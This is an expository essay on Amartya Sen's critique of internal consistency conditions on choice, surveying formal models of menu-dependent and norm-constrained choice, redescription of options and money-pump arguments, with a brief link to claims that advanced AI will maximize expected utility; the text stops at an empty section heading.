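# Amartya Sen's critique of internal consistency of choice, and what it means for the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

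## The consistency conditions and Sen's case against them

Internal consistency of choice is the idea that you can tell whether a person chooses rationally by comparing her choices with one another, without asking what she wants. Economists and decision theorists have proposed many such conditions. Under a typical one, if you take tea when the only alternative is coffee, you should not switch to coffee because the waiter mentions that there is also juice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen helped formulate these conditions before he turned against this use of them. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen calls the idea "essentially confused" because nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) extends the argument and adds formal models.

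### Choice functions and four conditions

The formal tool in this debate is the choice function. A menu S is the set of options open to a chooser on one occasion. A choice function C gives, for each menu S, the set C(S) of options she would choose from it. This set has at least one member and may have several. Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017) explain in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* that the members of C(S) are the options she finds acceptable, and that she later settles on one of them by some other procedure, such as tossing a coin.

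Four conditions link what she chooses from one menu to what she chooses from another.

- Alpha, or contraction consistency: an option that she chooses from a menu she also chooses from every smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, then C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S).
- Beta, or expansion consistency: if she chooses two options from a menu, then from any larger menu she chooses both or neither. If S ⊆ T and C(S) ∩ C(T) ≠ ∅, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).
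- Gamma: an option that she chooses from each of several menus she also chooses from their union. For two menus, C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T).
- The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP): if she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she never chooses y and rejects x from another menu containing both.

Paul Samuelson introduced WARP in 1938, Herman Chernoff studied alpha in the 1950s, and beta and gamma are Sen's own. WARP has two versions, which differ only when a chooser may accept several options at once. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) use the stricter one in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. It says that if she chooses x when y is on the menu, even if she accepts y as well, she may never choose y and reject x from another menu.

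If the set of options is finite and an observer knows her choice from every menu, then alpha and gamma hold together exactly when her choice function is rationalizable, meaning that she always picks the best options according to one fixed preference relation. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, credit this result to a 1971 paper by Sen. If her choices are rationalizable, alpha holds because an option that is at least as good as everything on a menu is at least as good as everything on any part of it, and gamma holds because an option that is best on two menus is best on their union. For the converse, we can define x to be at least as good as y when she chooses x from {x, y}, perhaps along with y. If she chooses x from a large menu S, then by alpha she also chooses it from every pair in S that contains it, so x is at least as good as everything in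 S. If x is at least as good as everything in S, she chooses it from each of those pairs, and since their union is S, repeated use of gamma shows that she chooses it from S.

A relation found in this way need not be transitive. Suppose someone likes sugar but cannot taste small differences. Cup x is slightly sweeter than y, and y is slightly sweeter than z, but she can taste only the difference between x and z. She accepts either cup from {x, y} and either from {y, z}, but only x from {x, z}. From all three she accepts x and y, since no cup tastes better to her than either. These choices satisfy alpha and gamma but violate beta, because she accepts both y and z from {y, z} but only y of the two when x is added. Replacing gamma with beta rules out such cases, since alpha and beta hold together exactly when the relation behind the choices is a complete, transitive ordering. WARP is equivalent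 to alpha and beta together.

The proviso about observing every menu is easy to overlook, but without it alpha and beta don't rule out circular preferences. In an example from Cantone and colleagues, a chooser takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. She violates neither condition as long as nobody offers her all three options at once. If somebody does, she violates alpha whichever option she takes, because she rejects that option in one of the pairs.

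These results matter because expected-utility theory presupposes such an ordering. An expected-utility maximizer attaches a number u to each outcome and ranks an option by the probability-weighted sum Σ pᵢu(oᵢ), and ranking by a single number always produces a complete, transitive ordering. The theory also needs axioms about risk, and Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, includes two of these, the strong independence axiom and the sure-thing principle, among the conditions he discusses. (Roughly, both require a chooser to ignore whatever two risky options have in common when ranking them.) Some writers on AI expect capable systems to be driven towards maximizing expected utility because other agents could otherwise exploit them. The argument usually relies on a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have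 kept or had for free, even though it knows the offers in advance. If a sensible chooser can violate alpha or beta, the pressure on such systems may not push them towards that ordering.

### Why choices cannot contradict one another

The view that Sen attacked comes from consumer theory. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, recalls that Samuelson hoped in 1938 for a theory of behaviour free of any trace of the concept of utility, and that Ian Little hoped in 1949 to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour. Historians disagree about how far such ambitions drove the technical work, but the theorems made them look attainable. If alpha and beta guarantee that a chooser acts as though she had an ordering, perhaps one can define rational choice by those conditions without referring to her mind.

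Sen objects that choices do not, by themselves, contradict each other as statements can. The statements "x is better than y" and "y is better than x" cannot both be true, and anyone who understands them can see this without knowing who made them or why. Choosing x on Monday and y on Tuesday is contradictory only if the first choice expresses the first statement and the second choice expresses the second. An observer cannot tell this from the choices alone and needs some view of what the chooser wanted.

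By Baccelli's account, Sen therefore distinguishes internal correspondence from consistency. Alpha, beta and the other conditions are forms of internal correspondence, patterns that may or may not hold between the parts of a choice function. Breaking one of these patterns is an inconsistency only if it is a failure for which one could fault the chooser. Sen takes the same approach in the main formal result of the 1993 paper, which extends Kenneth Arrow's General Possibility Theorem without imposing any internal consistency on social choice. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can satisfy a few mild conditions at once.

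In Sen's best-known case, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). Out of good manners, she takes nothing. Had there been a second apple (z), she would have taken y. So C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}. Alpha fails, since she chooses y from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller. WARP fails in both wordings, since she chooses x over y from one menu and y over x from the other. The choices don't violate beta, because neither menu produces a tie, and they can't test gamma, because one menu contains the other. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), who set out to reconcile Sen with the standard theory in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept that the pair of choices violates most of the usual conditions.

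Sen's 1997 paper illustrates a violation of gamma with a guest who likes apples better than mangoes but will not take the last apple. Offered a mango and one apple, she takes the mango, and she does the same when offered the mango and a different apple. Offered the mango and both apples, she takes an apple. She has chosen the mango from each of two menus but rejected it from their union.

Sen's tea invitation can be changed to violate beta by adding a tie. In his version, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts rather than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, which violates alpha. In an adaptation that is not Sen's, she is indifferent between tea and home when these are the only options, so C({tea, home}) = {tea, home}. When cocaine is added, she prefers home, so C({tea, home, cocaine}) = {home}. Alpha holds because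 she also accepts home from the smaller menu. Beta fails because she accepts both tea and home from the smaller menu but only home from the larger one. The looser wording of WARP does not count this as a violation, since she rejects nothing from the smaller menu, but the stricter wording does.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reason from such cases in three steps. The guest's choices, described as choices among fruits, violate a consistency condition. They no longer look odd once we learn that she cares about manners as well as fruit. The condition's appeal therefore depended on what we believed about her aims. Economists usually don't criticize people's goals and ask only whether their choices cohere given those goals. The argument applies even to this modest standard, because choices that cohere for someone with one set of goals may be incoherent for someone with another. An economist who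 observes a violation can conclude that at least one of two assumptions is false: that his list of options captures what the chooser cares about, or that she chooses coherently. He cannot determine which from her choices alone.

### Position, information and the freedom to refuse

The cases count against the consistency conditions for different reasons. In 1993 Sen sorted them under three headings, which *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien 2013) quotes: positional choice, the epistemic value of the menu, and the freedom to reject.

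The last apple is an example of positional choice, because the guest cares where an option stands among the others. Such choices can violate alpha endlessly. Someone too polite to take the largest slice of cake takes the next largest, and each time the host adds a bigger slice, she takes the one she had just declined. Position also matters outside etiquette, as in a 1957 example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell. An arbitrator proposes a settlement between two parties and tries to ensure that neither alone is disappointed, measuring disappointment by how far each falls short of the most it could have got. When the range of possible settlements shrinks, one party's maximum drops to what it was already getting. That party is no longer disappointed, so the arbitrator chooses a different settlement even though the old one is still available.

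In the tea example, the menu matters because the guest learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Luce and Raiffa gave a similar example. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then changes to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, which he takes as a sign of a good cook. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from that of the dinner guest choosing fruit. The diner's standard is well-cooked steak regardless of the menu, and only his evidence about the steak changes. But the dinner guest's standard, not taking the last fruit of its kind, can't be stated without referring to what else is in the basket. This makes the apple the harder case for anyone who wants to attribute all menu dependence to changing beliefs.

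Freedom to reject covers choices whose point depends on what the chooser turns down. Someone may fast when she could eat well. If the only meal available would leave her half-starved anyway, she may see little point in fasting and eat it. Sen's 1997 paper gives a political example, which Baccelli finds clearer. A reader under an authoritarian government takes the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing once the government bans the dissident one, because he refuses to let the government choose for him. Again, the smaller menu lacks only an option he would not have taken.

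Sen replied that none of this is framing. Psychologists speak of framing when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. A framing effect looks like a mistake because the decision has stayed the same. Adding a second apple to the basket changes the decision itself, and the guest responds to a fact about her situation. The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that every response to a change of menu is reasonable. Someone might switch from tea to coffee when juice is also offered, for no reason at all. To tell that person from the polite guest, we have to ask what each of them cares about. Sen's thesis is that we always have to ask this to judge whether choices are consistent.

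### Does alpha survive after all?

Baccelli separates two claims in the 1993 paper. He fully accepts that a formal condition on choice binds only given assumptions about the chooser's preferences, but he doubts that no such condition binds without exception. He argues for this doubt by re-examining whether alpha really fails in the three kinds of case.

Baccelli's sharpest objection concerns the tea invitation. If the guest hears first of tea alone and later of tea and cocaine, she accepts the first invitation and declines the second, as Sen describes. If she hears of them in the reverse order, she would presumably stay at home both times, because she would already know that her acquaintance keeps cocaine when he offers only tea. Alpha then holds. A choice function cannot represent this effect of order, because it is defined on a set of menus, not a sequence. Baccelli concludes that one should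 define the function only after the chooser has learned whatever all the menus reveal.

This succeeds only in part. A choice function can also record what a person would choose from each menu if she faced it. On that reading, the order of the menus doesn't matter. She would accept tea if offered only tea but decline both if offered tea and cocaine, which violates alpha. Baccelli is right that the violation disappears once her information is held fixed. But to hold it fixed, an observer must know what she learned from the offer and that she cares about it, and the observer can't learn either from her choices.

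For the other cases, Baccelli changes the objects of choice. The person who fasts cares about which menu she has, so he looks at her choices among menus. She prefers the menu with the good meal on it, and these choices satisfy alpha. The polite cake-eater always takes the second-largest slice, so if we list slices by rank instead of by physical identity, she chooses the same thing every time. (Whether one may redescribe options in this way is a large question in itself.) Baccelli grants that the original choice functions still violate alpha and claims only that these violations count for less. He also strengthens Sen's fruit basket example. If the host has already had some fruit, the guest can take the last apple without rudeness, but if he has not, she should leave it. The same menu then leads to different choices on different occasions, so no function from menus to choices exists, even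 though her conduct is sensible.

Baccelli defends the claim that a coherent chooser will satisfy alpha over some set of objects, though nobody can say which objects without knowing her preferences. This is little help to anyone who hoped to judge choices from the outside. Baccelli asks us to imagine that each of Sen's choosers has a twin who makes the same choices with the same initial beliefs but lacks the scruple. One such twin is a guest who leaves the last apple although he wants it and cares nothing for manners. Only the chooser with the scruple is making sense, but no test based only on their choices can tell the two apart.

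## Formal models of menu-dependent choice

To distinguish the polite guest from her twin, an economist has to include something in the theory besides their choices. Sen and others have built models that do this, showing that choices can depend on the menu and still follow exact rules. Some of these models fit any choices unless we add information from elsewhere, while one of the most precise excludes the guests Sen described.

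### Preferences that vary with the menu

Sen's 1997 paper starts from the idea that the act of choosing can itself matter to the chooser. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to claim it herself, so she takes a less comfortable one. Sen calls this chooser dependence, because her ranking of the chairs depends on who does the choosing. It often goes together with menu dependence, as with the dinner guest who leaves the last apple but might happily eat it if the host put it on her plate.

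To allow for both, Sen indexes the preference relation by chooser and menu, so we say that x is at least as good as y when person j chooses from menu S. Standard theory is the special case in which neither j nor S makes any difference. If the guest always chooses for herself, we can drop j and give her one ranking for each menu. She then ranks taking nothing above the apple when the menu is {x, y}, and the apple above taking nothing when it is {x, y, z}. Both times she chooses what she ranks highest, so she is maximizing, though not by a fixed ranking.

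Maximizing a fixed preference always produces choices that satisfy alpha and gamma, so a maximizer who violates either condition must have a preference that varies with the menu. But a maximizer whose preference varies with the menu could still satisfy both conditions, because her ranking of the options she turns down could change without affecting what she chooses.

Sen also offers an account in which the chooser's ranking stays the same across menus. She first limits herself to a permissible part of the menu, K(S), and then picks an option from it that she ranks no other permissible option above. In symbols, C(S) = M(K(S), R), where R is her ranking and M selects the options that have none ranked above them. The dinner guest always prefers an apple to nothing. When she can take nothing (x) or the only apple (y), K({x, y}) = {x}, so she takes nothing. When there are two apples, every option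 is permissible and she takes one.

Two theorems in the paper connect the accounts. For any such constraint, there is a menu-dependent preference that leads to the same choices. On each menu, it keeps her ranking of the permissible options and puts the impermissible ones below them. A fixed preference can't always match her choices, and it can't in the apple example because her choices there violate alpha. But it can match some constraints. For example, a vegetarian who always has something else to eat chooses just like a person who ranks meat last. The preference has to vary with the menu only if the permissibility of an option depends on what else is on offer.

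The two accounts predict the same choices, but a guest who obeys a rule still wants the apple, whereas one whose preference has changed does not. The guest's delight when the host leads her to the garden chair is easier to understand if she was obeying a rule and had wanted the chair all along.

### Gaps in a ranking

Menu dependence is easy to confuse with incomplete preference, which Sen treats in the same paper. Someone may be unable to rank two options because she hasn't finished comparing them, or because she thinks nobody could rank them, and she may still have to choose. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. It could not call either haystack best, but either was better than starving. Sen therefore asks only that a chooser take a maximal option, meaning that nothing else on the menu is better.

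Suppose she ranks y above x but cannot rank z against either. From {x, z} she accepts both, since she ranks neither above the other. From {x, y, z} she accepts y and z but rejects x, since she ranks y above it. This violates beta because she accepts both x and z from the smaller menu but accepts z without x from the larger one.

Her choices still satisfy alpha and gamma, however many gaps her ranking has, because the argument that a fixed preference guarantees both conditions applies to unbeaten options as well as best ones. Gaps in a fixed ranking can therefore explain violations of beta, but they can't explain the dinner guest's choices, which violate alpha.

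An observer who sees only what people finally take could still mistake one for the other. The chooser in the example might pick x from {x, z} on a whim, and later pick z from {x, y, z}. She would appear to have rejected z from the smaller menu and chosen it from the larger, in violation of alpha. The observer could rule out a violation only if he knew that she had also found z acceptable the first time.

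### Manners as a formal rule

Sen's constraint K(S) can be almost anything, so other economists have tried to write down particular norms. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, formalize the polite cake-eater's rule. If one slice is larger than all the others, she takes the second largest. If several tie for largest, she may take any of them.

With a large, a medium and a small slice on the table, she takes the medium one. If someone else takes the large slice first, she takes the small one, which violates alpha. She would also take the small slice if only the small and large slices were on the table. So she takes the small slice from each of two menus but not from their union, which violates gamma.

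Baigent and Gaertner nevertheless give conditions on a choice function that hold exactly when someone follows the rule. Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, uses a slightly weaker version of one of these conditions, which reverses gamma. If a chooser picks x over y and x over z, she must not pick x when all three are available. The chooser's departures from the standard conditions are regular enough for an observer to check.

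Bossert and Suzumura object that Baigent and Gaertner's formula does not match their own maxim. Under the maxim, the chooser may take either of two equally large slices, but the formula puts both in the choice set. The objection is weak if a choice set contains every option the chooser finds acceptable, because the formula then matches the maxim.

Bossert and Suzumura's other, more serious objection in *Social Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2007) is that the rule implicitly assumes everyone has the same preferences. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Under the rule, she should take the orange, but that isn't polite if everyone else at the table would rather have the orange. The rule works for cake because everybody wants the larger slice.

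Their own model drops this assumption. They represent a norm as a list N of pairs (S, w), each forbidding the chooser to take option w from menu S. The options on S that the norm does not forbid are admissible. Her choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if, for some fixed relation, she chooses from every menu exactly the admissible options that are at least as good, by that relation, as every other admissible option.

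For the apple, the list needs only one entry, which forbids y on the menu {x, y}. The fixed relation can rank y above both x and z. On {x, y} only x is admissible, so she takes nothing, and this tells us nothing about whether she likes apples. On {x, y, z} everything is admissible and she takes y. (If the apples are identical, she would accept either, and the relation would rank them as equals.)

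Even with the norm fixed, her choices can fail the test. Suppose the host insists that she take one of the two apples, so that the menu is {y, z}, and she will accept only z. Both apples are now admissible, but she has already taken y when z was available and admissible, so no fixed relation can explain both choices. Bossert and Suzumura say that she reveals x to be at least as good as y when she chooses x from some menu on which y is admissible. Their condition is that she must choose x from any menu on which x is admissible and she has revealed it to be at least as good as every admissible option. They prove that her choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable exactly when this condition holds. A stronger version, which also counts preferences revealed through a chain of choices, guarantees that the relation is an ordering.

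All this depends on fixing the norm beforehand. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so every choice function, however erratic, can be rationalized. If the norm forbids every option that the person did not choose from each menu, the admissible options are exactly the ones she chose, and a relation that ranks everything as equally good rationalizes her choices. Sen's constraint can likewise fit any choices, by setting K(S) equal to C(S), and so can preferences indexed by menu, by ranking whatever she chose from each menu above the rest.

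So a norm explains someone's choices only if we have some other reason to attribute it to her, such as what she says, what her society teaches, or what she does on other occasions. Bossert and Suzumura offer a way to include whichever norm we have grounds for, and don't claim that every list is a reasonable norm. In *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, Baigent (2007) concludes that economists will learn more from studying particular classes of norms than norms in general.

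Xu's paper models several norms within one framework and gives conditions for each that an observer could check. His modest chooser never takes the top option, even when it is the only one, so she takes nothing when offered a single slice of cake. Another chooser takes the middle option.

He also distinguishes two forms of protest. Under the strict form, someone who would refuse an option when it is the only one available always refuses it. Under the weak form, she refuses everything on a menu that contains only such options, but may choose anything on a menu that contains at least one option she would accept by itself. The reader who takes the official newspaper only while a dissident one is also on sale fits the weak form but not the strict one. An observer could therefore find out which of these norms, if either, a reader follows.

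### How many orderings does it take?

Another way to restrict these models is to count the orderings they use. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suppose that a person has several orderings and chooses exactly one option from each menu, the best according to one of those orderings. In their version of Luce and Raiffa's dinner example, a customer orders chicken when the choice is chicken or steak, but steak when frog's legs are also available. Two orderings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

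If there is no limit on the number of orderings, this model also fits any set of choices, since each menu could have its own ordering. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of orderings that can explain a person's choices. We learn more about her from the explanation when it requires fewer orderings.

With N options, N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices. To see why, let b be an option she does not choose from the full set. For every other option a, form an ordering that ranks a first and b second. If she chooses some a other than b, the ordering that ranks a first explains her choice. If she chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option, because she does not choose b from the full set. The ordering that ranks a missing option first then ranks b highest among the options on the menu.

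Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than the limit of N − 1 orderings tends to zero. A person whose choices among hundreds of options need only two or three orderings is therefore far from erratic.

For a chooser who always takes the second-best option, the number of orderings needed is log₂ N, rounded up, so each doubling of the number of options adds one. Suppose that four slices of cake, from largest to smallest, are a, b, c and d. Two orderings are enough, b–a–d–c and c–d–a–b. The second-largest slice on the menu ranks highest in the first ordering when the menu contains both a and b or neither, and in the second ordering when it contains exactly one of them.

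A voter who places candidates on a line from left to right and always picks the middle one needs many more orderings, greater than N − 6√N and at most N − √N + 1. Kalai and colleagues define this rule only for menus with an odd number of candidates, so that there is always a middle one. With 1,024 options, the general limit is 1,023 orderings, the second-best chooser needs 10, and the voter who picks the middle candidate needs between 833 and 993.

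These numbers also show the problem with counting orderings. The median voter's rule is as easy to state as the cake-eater's, and far easier than a list of 833 orderings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, which the voter tries to balance every time, would explain his choices better, but in their model only one ordering determines each choice. The cake-eater's ten orderings don't resemble her manners. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and agree with Sen that if we know someone cares about looking greedy, we should include that in the description of her options even when a few orderings would fit her choices. They recommend counting mainly when we know nothing about a person except her choices.

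They also acknowledge that the explanation of the dinner is attractive both because it uses few orderings and because it is easy to say when each one applies. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, develop this second point. They allow just two preferences, which might belong to two people or to two sides of one person, and study rules that assign each menu to one of the two preferences. One reason for stopping at two is that explaining choices by multiple orderings is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known.

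In one of their models, a parent lets a child decide on small menus and takes over when the menu grows. Once adding options has shifted control to the parent, adding more never shifts it back. They prove that choices fit this model exactly when alpha fails at most once along any chain of ever larger menus. The restaurant customer's choices fit, because once frog's legs are on the menu, adding other dishes doesn't remove them. The cake-eater's choices don't fit, since she can violate alpha any number of times as the menu grows.

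### Choosing in two stages

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti 2007) models a chooser who applies the same two criteria in the same order to every menu, rather than having different preferences for different menus. The chooser first eliminates every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion, then uses the second criterion to pick one option from the resulting shortlist. The first criterion can leave many pairs of options unranked. If it ranked every pair, this would be ordinary rational choice.

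They illustrate the procedure with an arbitrator who must pick one of three allocations. Allocation c is better than a for some people and worse for nobody, and no other allocation improves on another in this way. Allocation a is the fairest, followed by b and then c. The arbitrator first discards any allocation that another improves on at nobody's expense, then picks the fairest of the rest. She therefore picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, so her pairwise choices form a cycle. From all three she picks b, because she discards a in light of c, and b is fairer than c. This violates alpha, as does any choice from all the options in a cycle, but nothing about her procedure seems unreasonable.

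Unlike the models that fit any pattern of choices, this one makes predictions without any information about norms. Manzini and Mariotti prove that someone's choices fit it exactly when they satisfy two conditions. The first is a weakened form of WARP. If she picks x from {x, y} and from a larger menu that contains y, she never picks y from a subset of that larger menu that contains x. For example, someone who orders steak when the only other option is fish, and still orders steak when the restaurant adds a long list of pizzas, will not order fish when it adds only a few of those pizzas. The second condition, expansion, is gamma for people who choose exactly one option from each menu.

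Sen's mango chooser, who takes the mango over either apple alone but not when both apples are on offer, violates expansion and so falls outside the model. Adding more stages would not help. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if someone picks an option over each of its rivals in pairs, any fixed sequence of criteria that produces those choices will also select that option from the whole menu. For each apple, the first criterion that ranks it against the mango must rank the mango higher. That criterion removes the apple, if it is still there, before any later criterion could rule out the mango by comparison with it.

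The two-stage model cannot explain the guest who leaves the last apple, for the same reason, provided that she would also leave the other apple if it were the last. Nor can it explain the restaurant customer if he would choose chicken over frog's legs. The models of Kalai and colleagues and of Manzini and Mariotti cover different behaviour. Two orderings are enough to explain the guest's choices, which two stages cannot explain. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, however, construct a two-stage chooser whose choices require three orderings.

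Sen's constrained chooser also proceeds in two stages, but Manzini and Mariotti's model excludes her because it eliminates options differently at the first stage. In their model, an option is eliminated when something better is on the menu. Adding another option can lead to a previously rejected one being chosen only by eliminating a rival, as c eliminates a and so lets the arbitrator choose b. For the second apple to make her choose the first in this way, it would have to eliminate the option of taking nothing. It cannot, because she takes nothing when the second apple is the only one in the basket. She rules out the last apple because there is no other apple, and no fixed ranking of pairs can express that.

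## Does describing the options more fully remove the problem?

Models of menu-dependent choice change the theory of how people choose from a given list of options. Many of Sen's critics instead keep the theory and redescribe the options, counting an option as a different one when its circumstances differ. They argue that the dinner guest was never inconsistent, because taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different things to do. She ranks taking an apple and leaving another above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple, so she follows one fixed, transitive ranking both times.

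### Two cases where it works

Sen accepts redescription in a case he takes from the economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch and his wife have two cakes for dessert, and she invites him to choose first. He has his own favorite, but he cares more about what she would like, so he takes the cake she wants less. Suppose she wants the chocolate cake one evening and the almond cake the next. Frisch takes the almond cake and then the chocolate cake from the same menu, which looks erratic if an option is just a cake for him to eat. If an option also includes whether his wife gets the cake she wants, he chooses the same option both evenings.

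The tea invitation needs a different repair. Bossert and Suzumura summarize one that Walter Bossert proposed in 2001, which separates the guest's options from their possible consequences. Her options are tea, cocaine and staying home, but she ranks four consequences. From best to worst, they are tea in a house where nobody takes cocaine, being at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine herself. When her acquaintance offers only tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is, so she may accept. When he also offers cocaine, she knows that people take it there. She would rather be at home than have tea in such a house, so she declines.

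Her ranking of consequences never changes, but it does not by itself determine her first choice. She also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty that ranks the prospect of either a or b above d. A pessimist who judges each option by its worst consequence would stay home both times and satisfy alpha. An expected-utility maximizer might accept tea or stay home, depending on her utilities and probabilities. If b is worth 1 to her, d 0 and a −4, she accepts tea as long as she thinks the chance of cocaine in the house is below one in five. The offer of cocaine makes her certain it is there, so she stays home. A standard theory of choice under uncertainty can therefore handle the tea case without mentioning menus in the description of any consequence.

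### When every option carries its menu

The apple case is harder because the guest's concern is about what else is in the basket. The simplest fix is to make the menu part of every option, so that "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of one" are separate options. Sen objected in 1993 that choices from different menus could then no longer be compared. In a passage that Jullien quotes, Sen calls such definitions "quite hopeless" for this purpose.

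Three options x, y and z form seven menus: three with one option, three with two, and one with all three. If we tag each option with its menu, we get 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 tagged options, and none of them appears on two menus. Alpha applies only when one menu contains another, and WARP only when two menus share at least two options, so neither applies to the tagged menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that it becomes logically impossible to violate any of the usual conditions.

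We can also easily construct a ranking that fits the tagged choices by scoring each tagged option 1 if the person would choose it from its menu and 0 if not. Whatever the person chooses, it will then have the highest score available. This works as well for someone who switches from tea to coffee for no reason when juice is added as it does for the polite guest.

The same trade-off applies to the axioms of expected utility, as another of Sen's examples shows. A doctor, Dr. Chang, has enough medicine for only one of two gravely ill children. If he had to name one, he would choose the child with the slightly better chance of recovery, but he would rather draw lots than name either. If the outcomes are described only by which child gets the medicine, no expected-utility maximizer can have this preference, because the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its prizes and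 so cannot exceed the highest of them.

One can rescue expected utility theory by counting a child getting the medicine through a fair draw as a different outcome from her getting it because Dr. Chang picked her. The outcomes of the draw can then be worth more than those of choosing directly. But if the description of every outcome may include the lottery that produced it, no outcome appears in two lotteries, and the independence axiom no longer constrains any choices. Sen conceded that he knew of no theory that did better overall, and he did not conclude that we should give up expected utility.

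### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a middle course: count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking an apple when another remains can count as a different outcome from taking the last one, because manners make the difference matter. But having tea is the same outcome whether or not juice is also available, so a person who switches to coffee because juice is on offer is still choosing inconsistently.

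Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a formal framework that allows such a rule. For each option x, they specify when choosing x from one menu is indistinguishable, in the respects that matter, from choosing x from another, and they treat indistinguishable cases as one option. The result is the original choice function if every case counts as the same, and full tagging if no two cases do. They prove that redescribing options in this way never creates a violation of the standard conditions, though it may remove one.

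Their relation concerns what a person does rather than how bad it is. Taking the only pear in the bowl may be exactly as rude as taking one of many pears after the hostess has praised the apples from her own trees, but the two acts still count as different because they offend in different ways.

Alpha still rules out some choices if the options are described coarsely enough. Suppose that a basket holds one, two or all three of a set of three apples, and the guest may always take nothing. There are seven possible menus, and alpha applies to the twelve pairs in which one menu contains the other. If we tag each apple as "last" or "not last", a menu with one apple no longer sits inside any larger menu, because its apple has become a different option. The three menus with two apples still sit inside the menu with three, so alpha still applies to those three pairs. If the guest takes a particular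 apple from the full basket, she must also take it when one of the other two is gone. If she takes nothing instead, she violates alpha, and manners don't explain her choice because the apple wasn't the last one.

We can do better by including the reason for the scruple in the description of each apple. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses a similar case, in which someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He would be a coward if he stayed home when he could have gone climbing. We could treat "home when the only alternative is Rome" as a separate option, but then nobody could offer him a choice between that option and mountaineering. Gustafsson argues that the person may reasonably care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such. The option is therefore "home without being a coward". He could face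 a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps because he has already proved his courage on a harder climb.

The same move makes the test of the dinner guest stricter. Taking the last apple is not rude if the host has already had some fruit. Tagging that apple "polite" instead of "not last" makes it the same option as an apple from a fuller basket. Alpha now applies to some baskets with a single apple, and a guest violates it by refusing a polite last apple after taking one from a larger basket.

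### Does the rule concede Sen's point?

To apply Broome's rule, someone has to judge which differences justify a preference, and a list of choices doesn't contain that judgement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think that redescription reinforces Sen's argument. An economist can label the apples correctly only if he knows that the guest cares about manners and knows what those manners require. Otherwise he will list the options only as fruits, and her choices will look inconsistent. They reject Bossert and Suzumura's suggestion that a formal repair brings Sen and the standard theory into "peaceful co-existence", because the repair needs the information that Sen said was missing. Starting from preferences instead of choices doesn't help either, because we must list the options before we can ask whether someone's preferences over them are transitive.

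This seems right, and it applies to much simpler cases. Kalai and colleagues mention diners who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Their choices look sensible once we describe wines by quality and suppose the diners think the cheapest is undrinkable. But we find this explanation convincing because of what we know about wine lists. A diner with no such belief could place the same orders.

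Sen's external reference was the chooser's objectives, values or norms, whereas Broome's rule refers to what it is rational to care about. The difference matters for someone who refuses any apple picked on a Tuesday. Her choices are consistent given her own aims, but under Broome's rule a Tuesday apple is the same option as any other apple, so her choices are inconsistent. His rule therefore gives up economists' usual neutrality about people's goals. But without some limit on what people may care about, anyone could escape a charge of inconsistency by claiming to have a suitable concern.

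Describing the options more fully matters most when an agent stands to lose money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a series of offers leads her to pay for A when she could have kept it for free. She might avoid this by distinguishing between A after a small payment, which she still prefers to B, and A after a payment when she could have kept A, which she ranks below B. She would then refuse the offer. Gustafsson replies that if agents may draw such distinctions freely, a ban on cyclic preferences rules out no sequence of choices. He proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

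A familiar case seems to conflict with this principle. If a drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, perhaps she must be indifferent between the cups in each pair. The principle would then make one lump the same as two and two the same as three, but not one the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't.

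His reply to the fine distinction needs a further premise, that rationality requires indifference between A and "A when I could have kept A". He defends it by arguing about how rational agents should treat options they have already passed up. The premise matters because some of Sen's choosers care about this difference. The person who fasts when she could eat well values her hunger partly because she turned down a meal, and few people would call her irrational.

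### Any behaviour maximizes something

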